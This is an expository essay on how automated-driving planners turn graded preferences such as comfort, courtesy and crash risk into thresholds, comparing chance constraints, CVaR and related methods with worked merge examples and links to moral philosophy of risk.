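# Choosing thresholds when graded human preferences become hard constraints in automated driving

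## Turning a matter of degree into a limit

An automated vehicle's planner is the part of its driving program that chooses the vehicle's next path and speed, several times a second. Much of what people want from that choice is a matter of degree. They find a ride more or less smooth, a manoeuvre more or less considerate, and a risk more or less worth taking. Many planners, however, use constraints, which require a number that separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones. A threshold is any number at which the treatment of an option changes, and someone has to choose it. Deciding where to set it and how the planner should use it is partly a control engineering problem and partly a problem about people.

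Merging onto a motorway shows most of the difficulty. An automated car with one passenger is on a slip road that is about to end, and a human-driven car is coming up from behind in the lane it must join. The automated car can speed up and go in ahead or hold back and go in after, and it can do either more gently or more roughly, but its planner does not know what the other driver will do. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tests planners that must infer whether the approaching vehicle will yield or keep its speed. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) simulates a similar merge and picks the driver behind at random from a population in which 45% react promptly, 25% late, 20% weakly and 10% not at all.

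Suppose the planner is evaluating whether to pull in ahead of another car. The passenger wants a smooth ride, the other driver would rather not brake, and both want a low chance of a crash. Software can use these preferences only after each is converted into a quantity, and each loses some of its meaning in the conversion.

### Three preferences and their measures

Comfort is the easiest to measure. Passengers feel acceleration, measured in metres per second squared (m/s²), and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, measured in m/s³. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) uses a comfort profile of five numbers: the strongest acceptable throttle, braking and sideways acceleration, and the largest acceptable jerk along and across the direction of travel. A vehicle can compute all five quantities from its own motion.

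Published comfort limits vary. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets the limit for comfortable jerk at 0.9 m/s³. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) limits jerk to 1 m/s³ and both acceleration and braking to 1.25 m/s². Wongpiromsarn allows 1.5 m/s² for acceleration and 3.0 m/s² for braking, but gives no limit for jerk. Some of the variation probably comes from whose comfort the researchers have in mind. The strictest profile that Rothenhäusler and colleagues show comes from data on public transport, where standing passengers can lose their balance, while their "normal" driving profile assumes seated passengers.

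A peak value also leaves out duration and repetition. Wongpiromsarn's comfort rule counts only the worst instant of the manoeuvre, so one jolt gets the same score as five equal jolts, although a passenger trying to read would notice the difference.

Sensors cannot measure courtesy directly, so engineers use a physical quantity instead. Common choices are imposed braking, which is the deceleration that the automated vehicle's manoeuvre forces on another driver, and the clearance left between the cars. Imposed braking has long been used in MOBIL, a lane-changing model from traffic simulation that Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008) describe in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*. MOBIL permits a lane change only if the new follower need not brake harder than about 4 m/s². A "politeness factor" then sets how much the neighbours' loss counts against the driver's own gain. At 0 the driver ignores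 them, and at 1 their acceleration counts as much as the driver's own. The 4 m/s² limit is there to prevent accidents and only the factor represents courtesy, so MOBIL uses the same physical quantity for both safety and courtesy. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) still uses 4 m/s² as its average value, while Wongpiromsarn sets a stricter limit of 2.75 m/s² for the car behind.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) uses a broader measure, the increase in the other driver's overall cost, which covers safety, speed and comfort. When this term was given more weight in a simulated merge, the automated car left a larger gap and the human driver braked less. The paper offers three baselines for measuring the increase: the automated car is absent, does everything it can to help, or carries on as before. Choosing between them involves a judgement about what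 each driver is entitled to. All three baselines agree for a merge, but they disagree when a human driver turns right in front of an automated car coming from the left. If the baseline is the automated car carrying on, the human would have had to slow down anyway, so the courteous car goes first. Under the other two baselines, it gives way.

A measure that counts only the other driver's interests can still miss what people mean by consideration. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), participants rated how considerate several simulated cars were, and they gave the lowest rating to the car that optimised only the human's reward. That car hardly hindered the other driver, but after the human had merged and the lane was free, it made seemingly random moves instead of completing its own merge.

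Planners often calculate the risk of a crash by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. The safety standards that Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) review in *Risk Management Core* also define risk in terms of probability and harm. The probability comes from predictions of where other road users will go. Harm is harder to quantify. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) rate it from 0 to 1 with a model they fitted to American crash records. The model uses the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle of impact and the area struck. They deliberately leave out property damage, age and gender, and they decline to say whether death is worse than a life-long injury.

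Multiplying the probability of harm by its severity discards information. A 1 in 100 chance of harm 0.01 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm 1 give the same product, but few people would call the likelier scrape and the less likely death the same risk. Geisslinger and colleagues address this by adding a separate term for the greatest possible harm.

A single risk figure also doesn't show who bears the risk. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses two figures, one for the automated car and one for the other road user. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, go further and argue that the risk of the same event differs with each road user's perspective. For example, overtaking through another car's blind spot and cutting in may be low-risk for the automated car, while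 the people in the slower car feel unsafe. Across 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that accounted for both perspectives raised the automated car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk per other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with a planner that considered only the automated car. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty about the automated car by hand, so the result is better evidence that perspective matters than of how much it matters.

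### From a measure to a hard constraint

Once a preference has a measure, a designer can give it a limit, the value above which an outcome counts as a violation. With a limit of 3 m/s² on imposed braking, the condition is

imposed braking ≤ 3 m/s².

A violation score records how far an outcome exceeds the limit. If the limit is 3 m/s² and the merge makes the driver behind brake at 3.4 m/s², the score is 0.4. At 2.2 m/s², the score is zero because there is no violation. A hard constraint rules out every option that exceeds the limit, whatever its other merits.

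A hard limit is appealing partly because anyone can check an inequality. Given the limit and the vehicle's log, an auditor should reach the same verdict as the manufacturer. A refusal is also easy to explain. For example, the car waited because going in ahead would have forced the other driver to brake at 3.4 m/s². Geisslinger and colleagues value their own constraint, a maximum acceptable risk, partly for this reason. They argue that publishing the figure lets other road users understand the car and lets society debate how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility. Salem and colleagues similarly argue for stating risk explicitly so that manufacturers can document it and discuss it with approval agencies, but they concede that documentation will not make everyone agree on what "safe" means.

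The other advantage of a hard constraint is that a good score elsewhere cannot make up for violating it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues contrast it with a penalty for harsh driving, which is weighed against progress using an adjustable weight. A penalty makes violations rarer, but the best available plan still includes one whenever the gain is large enough.

Scoring systems for driving plans can combine hard constraints with preferences that trade off against each other. *Driving on Registers* (2026) describes how NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, combines its scores. It multiplies by the scores for collisions and leaving the drivable area, so one complete failure brings the whole score to zero. It adds the scores for comfort and progress, so these can compensate for each other. Comfort is also a pass-or-fail test, but an otherwise perfect plan that fails it still scores about 0.83, because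 comfort carries 2 of the 12 points in the additive part under the weights Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) give in *When the Score Becomes the Target*. A cutoff therefore makes a hard constraint only if the planner also cannot trade a failure for gains on other criteria.

Because hard constraints cannot be traded against other goals, they can leave the planner with no acceptable path. If the slip road is about to end and the other car is close, for example, every available path may break some limit. Such a situation is called infeasible, and the designer has to decide in advance what the planner will do in it. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner sorts candidate paths into four levels of validity and chooses from the highest level that contains any. When no path meets the full requirements, it ignores comfort and travel time and minimises only risk.

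Uncertainty makes infeasibility much more common. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, point out that if disturbances follow a bell curve, they can be arbitrarily large, so no plan can meet a constraint with complete certainty. A car required to have zero probability of collision would never join a motorway. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

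Tight limits can make driving worse even when they leave the car some options. Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained simulated drivers with no comfort limits, then with an "aggressive" profile that matches the extremes of human driving, then with a tighter, normal profile. They enforced each profile by removing every command that would break it. With their best-performing method, the share of cars that reached their goal fell from 98.7% to 96.9% to 92.7%, and the share that collided rose from 0.48% to 1.65% to 2.27%. They regard the first decline as minor because the unlimited cars avoided collisions with last-second swerves that no human driver would make and no passenger would accept. That reasoning is fair for the first step but doesn't apply to the second, because both profiles lie within the range of human driving. In the second step, limits meant for passenger comfort removed braking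 and steering that would have prevented crashes.

### What a cutoff does to a graded preference

With the limit at 3 m/s², imposed braking of 2.99 passes and 3.01 fails, although no driver could feel the difference. Under a hard constraint, 3.01 and 8 fail equally, although 8 m/s² is an emergency stop and the hardest the merging car can brake in Wongpiromsarn's simulation. Their violation scores are 0.01 and 5, so a method that uses the score can act on the difference. Braking of 0.5 and 2.99 both score zero, so neither the constraint nor the score distinguishes them.

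Small changes in the limit can therefore reverse a decision. Kesting and colleagues describe a car travelling at 50 km/h, 50 metres from a traffic light that has just turned amber. Stopping requires initial braking of about 3.6 m/s². The simulated driver carries on through the light if the limit is 2 m/s² and stops if it is 4 m/s². Both limits are defensible, 2 m/s² as comfortable braking and 4 m/s² as safe braking.

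The flat region below the limit matters most when a planner learns to maximise a score. Zhu and colleagues compared the planner Plan-R1 before and after such training. Its overall score improved, but its average peak jerk along the direction of travel rose by 0.14 m/s³ when the surrounding traffic replayed recorded journeys and by 0.21 m/s³ when the traffic reacted. The pass-or-fail comfort score did not clearly change in the first setting and fell by 0.009 in the second. The increases in jerk were small, but the comfort score barely reflected them. The cutoff does not always change which planner scores highest. In another comparison, the leading planner kept its lead when the researchers replaced the cutoff with three different graded scores.

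Flatness can also be deliberate. Wongpiromsarn treats all risks at or below a threshold as equally acceptable, so that lower-ranked preferences can affect the choice once the important ones are satisfied well enough. Otherwise, a planner that put collision risk first would keep pursuing tiny reductions in it, and comfort would hardly ever affect the plan.

### Four methods and the numbers they need

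Planners differ in how they handle a limit when they cannot guarantee meeting it, or when meeting it would require too large a sacrifice. Most use one of four methods, and a person still has to choose at least one number in each.

A chance constraint caps the probability of a violation. In the merge, it might require that the probability of forcing the other driver to brake harder than 3 m/s² be at most 5%. The designer chooses both the braking limit and the maximum probability, called the risk level.

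Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for how severe the bad cases are. It averages the outcomes within a worst share, such as the worst 5%, and the planner keeps that average within a limit. The designer chooses both the share and the limit.

A soft penalty grows with the violation score, but it doesn't forbid any violation, because a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh it. The designer has to choose the penalty's weight, which sets how much one unit of violation counts relative to other goals. If the penalty applies only above some limit, the designer has to choose that limit as well.

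Lexicographic ordering compares options on the most important preference first and uses the next one only to break ties. It requires an order of preferences. Exact ties are rare, so it also requires a tolerance, which is how far an option may fall short of the best score and still count as tied.

Real planners combine these approaches. For a merge, Wongpiromsarn ranks collision first, then the braking of the car behind, then the time gaps between cars, then comfort. CVaR is applied to the first three, over the worst 5% of cases for collision and the worst 10% for the other two. The comfort rule uses a weight to balance harsh acceleration against sharp curves. Wongpiromsarn set all these numbers by hand and leaves learning thresholds and priorities from expert demonstrations or observed safety outcomes to future work.

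## Limiting how often the line may be crossed (chance constraints)

With X for the graded quantity, L for its limit and ε for the risk level, a chance constraint is the condition

P(X > L) ≤ ε.

In the merge, X is imposed braking, L is 3 m/s² and ε is 5%. Lew and colleagues state the constraint equivalently as a limit on a percentile, known as the value at risk. In the merge, this means the 95th percentile of imposed braking must not exceed 3 m/s².

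Chance constraints address the freezing robot problem, in which a planner that requires certainty about other drivers can never merge. They express the tolerable doubt as a number, such as 5%, that an engineer can design a planner around and a regulator can compare with vehicle logs. If drivers behind had to brake too hard in 12% of merges, something is wrong with the predictions or the planner. Chance constraints also let a designer cap harsh braking at one frequency and collisions at a far lower one without deciding how many instances of harsh braking are as bad as one crash.

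### A rule that holds almost always

*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presents the method as a way of planning over time under uncertainty. The method grew out of work for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule the production, storage and distribution of heating oil when demand depended on the weather. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) recounts this history. The first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game, which meant planning against a "clairvoyant malevolence" that weather does not have. Company policy was to meet all demand, but some weather would have made that impossible. The researchers found that the company had already fallen short several times, and that relieving those crises had required extraordinary measures outside its control. They therefore modelled the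 policy as a rule that would hold almost all the time.

Much of this carries over to a merge, since no car can keep joining dense traffic without sometimes inconveniencing someone. A less comfortable parallel is that the oil model could leave out what happened during a shortage because other people dealt with it, just as the driver behind has to deal with a merge that goes wrong.

Charnes and colleagues also note that the probability in the constraint can be total or conditional. Suppose one approaching car in twenty is so fast that merging ahead of it is certain to force hard braking. A planner that merges ahead of every car could satisfy a total cap of 5%, averaged over all merges. It would fail a conditional cap of 5%, applied to each merge given the sensor data, because the probability is 100% for the fast cars. Meeting the conditional cap in every merge guarantees meeting the total cap,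 but not the other way round. Planners normally use conditional probabilities, while fleet logs provide totals, so an engineer and a regulator who both say "5%" may mean different things.

### The safety margin in the Gaussian case

*Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) shows that, under certain conditions, a problem with chance constraints has a "deterministic equivalent", which contains no random quantities. The simplest case is when the prediction follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

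Let the planner predict imposed braking with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The limit then lies (L − μ)/σ standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of exceeding it is the area under the bell curve beyond that point. To keep that area at or below ε, the limit must lie at least z standard deviations above the mean, where z is the point on the standard bell curve with an area of ε beyond it. Rearranging gives

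μ + zσ ≤ L.

The planner can now use an ordinary limit on the mean, lowered by a safety margin of zσ, where z is about 1.64 for ε = 0.05 and about 3.09 for ε = 0.001. If σ is 0.4 m/s² and the limit is 3 m/s², the planner may go in ahead when it expects to impose at most 2.34 m/s² at the 5% level, or 1.76 m/s² at the 0.1% level.

Cutting the risk level fifty-fold therefore less than doubles the margin. That is worthwhile if the bell curve is accurate far from its centre, where the data are thinnest. The margin also depends on how well the planner predicts, as well as on the chosen risk level. With σ at 0.2 m/s², the same 5% risk level allows expected braking of up to 2.67 m/s². Better sensors would therefore make the car more assertive even if the limit and the risk level stayed the same.

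### One moment or the whole manoeuvre

A merge takes several seconds, and a planner usually checks its constraints at a series of time steps. It can cap the probability of a violation at each step (an individual chance constraint) or the probability of any violation during the manoeuvre (a joint chance constraint).

Lew and colleagues warn that capping the risk at each moment does not bound the risk over the whole trajectory. A three-second merge with ten steps a second has 30 steps. If each step carries a 5% risk of violation and the risks are independent, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If violations occur at every step or at none, because the outcome depends only on whether the driver behind is paying attention, the probability is still 5%.

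A common remedy uses the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the planner can keep the joint risk at or below 5% by limiting each of the 30 steps to a thirtieth of that, about 0.17%. In the Gaussian case, this raises the margin at each step from 1.64 to 2.94 standard deviations.

The result is safe but often too cautious. A single spell of hard braking covers many steps, and the sum counts it once for each step. Shorter time steps make this worse. At 100 steps a second, the same merge has 300 steps and needs a margin of 3.59 standard deviations, although the cars move exactly as before. Lew and colleagues note that methods of this kind can become infeasible as the time steps shrink.

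The steps need not have equal shares. *CC-VPSTO* (Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) cites Ono and Williams (2008) as an example of the additive approach, and work in that line treats the division of the total as a further decision, called risk allocation. If the gap is tightest during the middle second of the merge, the planner could give those ten steps 0.4% each and the other twenty 0.05% each, which still adds up to 5%. The margin in the middle second would fall from 2.94 to 2.65 standard deviations, and the margin elsewhere, where there is room to spare, would rise to 3.29. The other driver may object to this division because it allows the most risk when the two vehicles are closest.

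Lew and colleagues avoid the sum. Their planner simulates many complete futures, takes the worst moment of each, and applies a CVaR constraint to those moments. This constraint is stricter than a joint chance constraint at the same risk level, so meeting it guarantees that the joint constraint is met too. Brudermüller and colleagues also look at the worst moment of each future, but they use the share of futures that break the limit to estimate the joint probability. Both methods account for correlation between moments because they simulate each future from start to finish.

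### From one plan to an hour of driving

European rules for automated vehicles give 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative ceiling. A planner that makes ten plans a second makes 36,000 an hour. If each plan received an equal share of the ceiling, it could carry a risk of at most

10⁻⁷ ÷ 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹².

Planning papers often set ε near 0.05, which is about 18 billion times larger. Taken literally, a 5% limit on each of 36,000 plans an hour would allow 1,800 violations an hour, or one every two seconds.

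No well-designed planner drives like that, and the two numbers are not directly comparable, partly because successive plans are not independent trials. When a car looks three seconds ahead and replans every tenth of a second, thirty plans cover the same moment. If the driver behind is inattentive, all thirty carry a high risk of the same event, and adding up their risks counts that event thirty times.

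The car also carries out only the first tenth of a second of each plan before replanning. If the driver behind fails to make room, the car can often still drop back. Much of the calculated risk therefore never materialises, because the calculation assumes that the car will follow the whole plan whatever the other driver does. But each new plan may use the full 5% allowance again, so the car can stay at the limit for as long as the situation lasts, and capping the risk of each plan does not cap the total.

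Finally, making someone brake at 3.1 m/s² violates the limit in the example but normally hurts nobody, so the violation rate alone doesn't give the death rate. If a car merges 20 times an hour with a joint risk level of 5% per merge, it causes one violation an hour on average. To stay within 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour, no more than one in ten million of those violations could be fatal. Knowing ε is not enough to tell whether that holds, because it depends on how strict the limit is and on what both drivers do next.

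The comparison is more worrying when the constraint concerns collisions, because a true 5% chance of a crash per merge would mean a crash an hour. A planner that uses such a figure must be relying on something else to prevent crashes, such as a buffer around the obstacle, emergency braking or predictions that exaggerate the danger. For instance, *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds a 3-metre buffer to the sizes of the car and the obstacle, so the car can enter the buffer without hitting the obstacle.

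### The same sum in ethics

Moral philosophers have also met this adding-up problem. Some theories forbid certain acts absolutely, such as killing an innocent person, and their defenders must explain what to do when it is uncertain whether an act is of that kind. A natural answer is to permit the act if the probability that it breaks the prohibition is below some threshold t, which works like the risk level in a chance constraint.

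Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sets out. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting a skier will save that skier's ten. Shooting is right if the skier means to kill and absolutely forbidden if the skier is unaware of the danger. Each skier is innocent with probability p, independently of the other, so the probability that at least one is innocent is

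1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

With p at 4% and the threshold at 5%, a marksman may shoot each of the two skiers if the shots are judged separately. The probability for the pair is 7.84%, which is above the threshold, so it seems that the marksman may not shoot both.

The difficulty remains even if the threshold applies only to single acts and nobody needs to assess the pair, because the marksman might be able to hit both skiers with one bullet. That single act has a risk of 7.84%, and it is hard to believe that shooting them with two bullets is permissible but shooting them with one is not.

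In another reply, *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) argue that the threshold view escapes the paradox if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of being wronged, however many bullets the marksman uses. In traffic, this would mean capping the risk to each road user instead of the total. But risks still add up when one person faces several of them, as a cyclist might when meeting the same fleet every morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports an objection from Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, that individual caps favour exposing many people to risks just below the threshold, even if someone is certain to suffer, over exposing one person to a risk just above it.

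Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends judging each choice separately. On this view, a marksman who shoots both skiers with a single bullet still makes two choices, because the marksman could have spared either one. If the only options are to shoot both or neither, there is just one choice, and shooting becomes impermissible, a result that Tarsney concedes is extremely counterintuitive. Separate judgement also lets risk accumulate. In Tarsney's example, a thousand independent 1% risks of killing an innocent person make at least one such death about 99.996% certain. A lifetime "moral risk budget" would prevent this, but Tarsney finds it implausible that a person may not take a risk that someone else may take, merely because that person has already used up their budget.

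A budget is easier to defend for a fleet than for a person, because a manufacturer can design to an average rate per hour without making any car drive timidly to compensate for earlier risks. The manufacturer must still specify whether ε applies to a time step, a manoeuvre, an hour or a person exposed. As the examples above show, the same 5% can describe a cautious merge or a reckless one, depending on that choice.

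### Where the risk level comes from

A simpler problem for the threshold view is justifying any particular value of t. Tarsney asks how a 27% chance of breaking a promise could be entirely acceptable and a 28% chance strictly forbidden. Tarsney's answer uses stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of moral worth and more likely to reach some level. In the simplest cases, where an agent chooses between a safe but less attractive option and one that might be forbidden, the safe option dominates once the probability of wrongdoing reaches 50%. This gives the threshold a principled basis, but a 50% threshold is far too lax for serious harms, as in Tarsney's example of a judge with a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person.

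Recent engineering papers do not derive the risk level ε. Brudermüller and colleagues call it "user-provided" and mention 95% satisfaction as an example. Their method is for settings where violations are "undesirable but not catastrophic", and they test it on tasks such as moving a robot arm past a box on a conveyor belt. *DRCC-LPVMPC* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets ε to 0.10 for a controller that steers around obstacles and lists it among the "tuning parameters". Chang and colleagues call ε a "user defined risk tolerance" and give 0.05 as an example, but their parameter table omits it. They tested their controller on a full-size vehicle and in 100 simulations under each of three conditions. In the simulations with poor GPS, it kept the car clear of the obstacle in 97% of runs, compared with 67% for a standard safety filter. Without knowing ε, a reader cannot tell whether the 3% failure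 rate was above or below what the designers meant to allow.

This is reasonable in papers meant to show that an algorithm works for whatever ε a user supplies, but it means a value such as 0.05 is not evidence of what passengers or other drivers would accept. None of the three papers identifies the user or explains how that person should choose ε.

### When the predicted distribution is wrong

The arithmetic so far assumes that the planner's probabilities are correct, but estimating them from samples introduces error. Suppose a plan has a true violation probability of 10%. In 100 simulated futures, it will have five or fewer violations about 6% of the time and so appear to meet a 5% cap. A planner that searches many candidate plans will tend to find ones that pass by luck. Brudermüller and colleagues correct for this by requiring the violation rate in the samples to be below the cap. For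 95% confidence that a given plan's true risk is at most 5%, for example, the planner should accept no more than one violation in 100 samples. This accounts for sampling error, but it does not help if the simulated drivers behave unlike real ones.

Distributionally robust methods address that problem by requiring the constraint to hold for every distribution in a set. A simple version uses the predicted mean and standard deviation but doesn't assume the distribution is Gaussian. Cantelli's inequality then gives a margin of √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations, which is 4.36 for ε = 0.05 and 31.6 for ε = 0.001, the latter much larger than the Gaussian margin. With σ at 0.4 m/s² and a limit of 3 m/s², the 5% level still allows expected braking of 1.26 m/s². The 0.1% level would lower that maximum to about −9.6 m/s², so the car could never go in ahead.

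Fang and colleagues choose their set of distributions less pessimistically. They record how far the car's state differs from what their simplified vehicle model predicted, and they require the constraint to hold for every distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the recorded errors. This distance reflects how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. In simulations of a 1:43 scale racing car, a conventional controller came within 4 mm of the obstacles, and it collided in all 40 trials once the researchers added random disturbances. The robust controller kept at least 1.4 cm away.

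It is unclear how much of that gain comes from ε. The researchers held ε at 0.10 and the radius of the set at 0.08 while varying a penalty weight. As the size of this weight rose from 0.12 to 0.20, the average clearance at the first obstacle grew from 1.9 to 3.5 cm. The car became much more cautious at the same nominal risk level, so knowing ε alone is little help in predicting how it drives.

Conformal prediction sets the margin from past errors. A designer might take 199 recorded merges that were not used to build the predictor and measure how far the imposed braking exceeded the prediction in each. For ε = 0.05, the margin is the 190th smallest of those errors. If the next merge is drawn from the same population as the recorded ones, the braking will exceed the prediction plus the margin with probability at most 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

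That guarantee is an average over merges, so it can hold while the margin is regularly too small for fast-approaching cars. It can also fail when conditions change, for instance when a more assertive planner makes other drivers react differently. The method needs more data as ε shrinks, with a minimum of 19 recorded merges for ε = 5%, 999 for 0.1%, and about 360 billion for 2.8 × 10⁻¹². At that last level, any figure a planner computes comes from its assumptions about the tail rather than from observation.

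### Slight and severe violations count the same

Even with perfect predictions, a chance constraint limits the probability of a violation regardless of its size. Suppose the limit on braking by the driver behind is 3 m/s² and ε is 5%. One way of merging has a 6% chance of making that driver brake at 3.1 m/s² and otherwise stays within the limit. Another has a 4% chance of forcing an emergency stop at 8 m/s². The planner must reject the first and may choose the second, though most drivers would surely prefer the first.

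The constraint also does not limit how severe the allowed violations are. Once a possible future counts as a violation, making it worse does not count further against the limit, so a planner that optimizes for a quicker merge can save time by driving more roughly in those cases.

Operations researchers raised a related complaint decades ago. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, a critique in *Management Science*, compares chance-constrained programming with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner makes a second decision after the uncertainty resolves and incurs a penalty for any correction needed. It concludes that the chance-constrained method is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and finds little evidence that people apply it with the necessary care. For the merge, recourse would mean including what the two drivers do after the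 gap turns out to be too small, and how that affects them.

A designer can set several chance constraints, each with its own risk level, and Brudermüller and colleagues note that their formulation extends to this case. A planner could allow braking above 3 m/s² in 5% of merges, above 5 m/s² in 0.1% and above 7 m/s² in one merge in a million. This would exclude the emergency stop in the example. However, someone would have to justify three times as many numbers, and braking at 5.1 m/s² would still count the same as braking at 6.9 m/s². CVaR takes severity into account directly, by averaging over the worst cases instead of counting them.

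## Limiting the average of the worst outcomes (CVaR)

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst share of cases. For the merge with a 6% chance of imposing 3.1 m/s², the worst 5% is all braking at 3.1 m/s², so the CVaR is 3.1 m/s². For the merge with a 4% chance of an emergency stop at 8 m/s², four-fifths of the worst 5% is emergency stops and the rest is braking of at most 3 m/s², so the CVaR is between 6.4 and 7 m/s². A CVaR limit of 3.5 m/s² therefore permits the first merge and rules out the second, the opposite of the chance constraint's result.

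The argument for CVaR is that a constraint on a graded preference should still depend on how far an outcome exceeds the limit. Under CVaR, every additional m/s² in the worst share of outcomes raises the average, so a planner that makes its rare violations worse to save time moves closer to the limit on that average. CVaR also holds severe outcomes to lower probabilities than mild ones. Since braking can't be negative, an average of at most 3 m/s² over the worst 5% means that the probability of imposing 5 m/s² or more is at most 3%, and the probability of imposing 8 m/s² or more is at most 1.9%. One CVaR constraint can therefore partly replace several chance constraints set at different severities.

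### Calculating the average

CVaR became practical for planning largely because of a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, developed for investment portfolios. With X for the outcome and s for the worst share, it is

CVaR = the minimum over t of { t + (1/s) · E[max(X − t, 0)] }.

Here t is a trial cutoff, and max(X − t, 0) is how far an outcome exceeds the cutoff, or zero if it doesn't. E averages that excess over all outcomes, and dividing by s rescales it to an average over the worst share alone.

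The rescaling is correct only if exactly a share s of outcomes exceeds t, and taking the minimum ensures this. Raising t by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by that amount times P(X > t)/s. The total therefore falls while more than a share s of outcomes exceeds t, and stops falling when exactly that share does. At that point t is the value at risk, which for s = 5% is the 95th percentile. The formula then gives this percentile plus the average amount by which the worst 5% of outcomes exceed it, which equals the average of the worst 5%.

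A planner can therefore search for the best manoeuvre and the right t together, without first finding the percentile. For portfolios, Rockafellar and Uryasev show that this search is convex when the loss is convex, so it cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Value at risk lacks this property. The benefit is smaller for driving because going in ahead and going in behind are separate solutions with no acceptable compromise between them.

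CVaR notation differs between papers, which makes it easy to misread when comparing them. Rockafellar and Uryasev label CVaR by the confidence level, so their 0.95 means the worst 5%, while Lew and colleagues label it by the worst share and would write 0.05. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) averages the lower tail instead of the upper one because it measures clearance, and less clearance is worse.

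### Coherent risk measures

The main theoretical argument for CVaR also comes from finance. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) adapt it to robots by imagining an agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the costs their robot might cause. The size of the deposit is the measured risk, and a coherent measure satisfies four axioms. Monotonicity means that if one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit must be at least as large. Translation invariance means that adding a guaranteed cost of €100 raises the deposit by exactly €100. Positive homogeneity means that doubling every cost doubles the deposit. Subadditivity means that the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

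CVaR satisfies all four, along with two further axioms that Majumdar and Pavone propose. They argue that a robot using a measure without these properties can make choices nobody would defend. One popular measure, for example, penalises risk by adding the variance of the cost to its mean. Suppose one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely situations, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same situations. The first is never worse, but it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44, so the robot picks the second. The first controller gets the higher score because its costs vary more, although the extra variation comes from doing better in one situation.

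Value at risk fails only subadditivity. Suppose two delivery robots each have an independent 4% chance of causing €10,000 of damage. The value at risk for the worst 5% is zero for each robot, because damage is less likely than 5%. The probability that at least one causes damage is 7.84%, so the value at risk for the pair is at least €10,000. An agency that set deposits by value at risk would require nothing from two owners with one robot each, but €10,000 from one owner with both. That owner could avoid paying by splitting the business. The arithmetic is the same as in Jackson and Smith's skiing case. With CVaR, the deposit is €8,000 for each robot and €10,320 for the pair, which is less than the €16,000 total for separate owners.

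The case for subadditivity is less clear inside a single car. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that it applies to low-level control, where a robot cannot carry out the two tasks separately. In a merge, the passenger's jolt and the other driver's braking come from the same manoeuvre, so neither is a hedge against the other. Another of their examples is more relevant to driving. One option leads to a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The other leads to a loss of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. Value at risk over the worst 30% is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so it ranks the second as better despite the possible catastrophe. CVaR is about 2.7 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second.

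Coherence also gives some protection against wrong predictions. Any coherent measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst 5%, that set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as predicted. If a planner underestimates the chance of a distracted driver by a factor of ten but is otherwise accurate, the true distribution is still in the set. If the planner gives distraction a probability of zero, CVaR gives no protection against it, because every distribution in the set also gives it a probability of zero.

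### When CVaR adds nothing to a chance constraint

Meeting a CVaR limit guarantees meeting the matching chance constraint. Every outcome in the worst 5% is at least as bad as the 95th percentile, so their average is too. If that average is at or below 3 m/s², the 95th percentile must be as well, which is what a 5% chance constraint requires. The reverse does not hold. The merge with a 4% chance of an emergency stop meets the chance constraint, but its CVaR is more than twice the limit.

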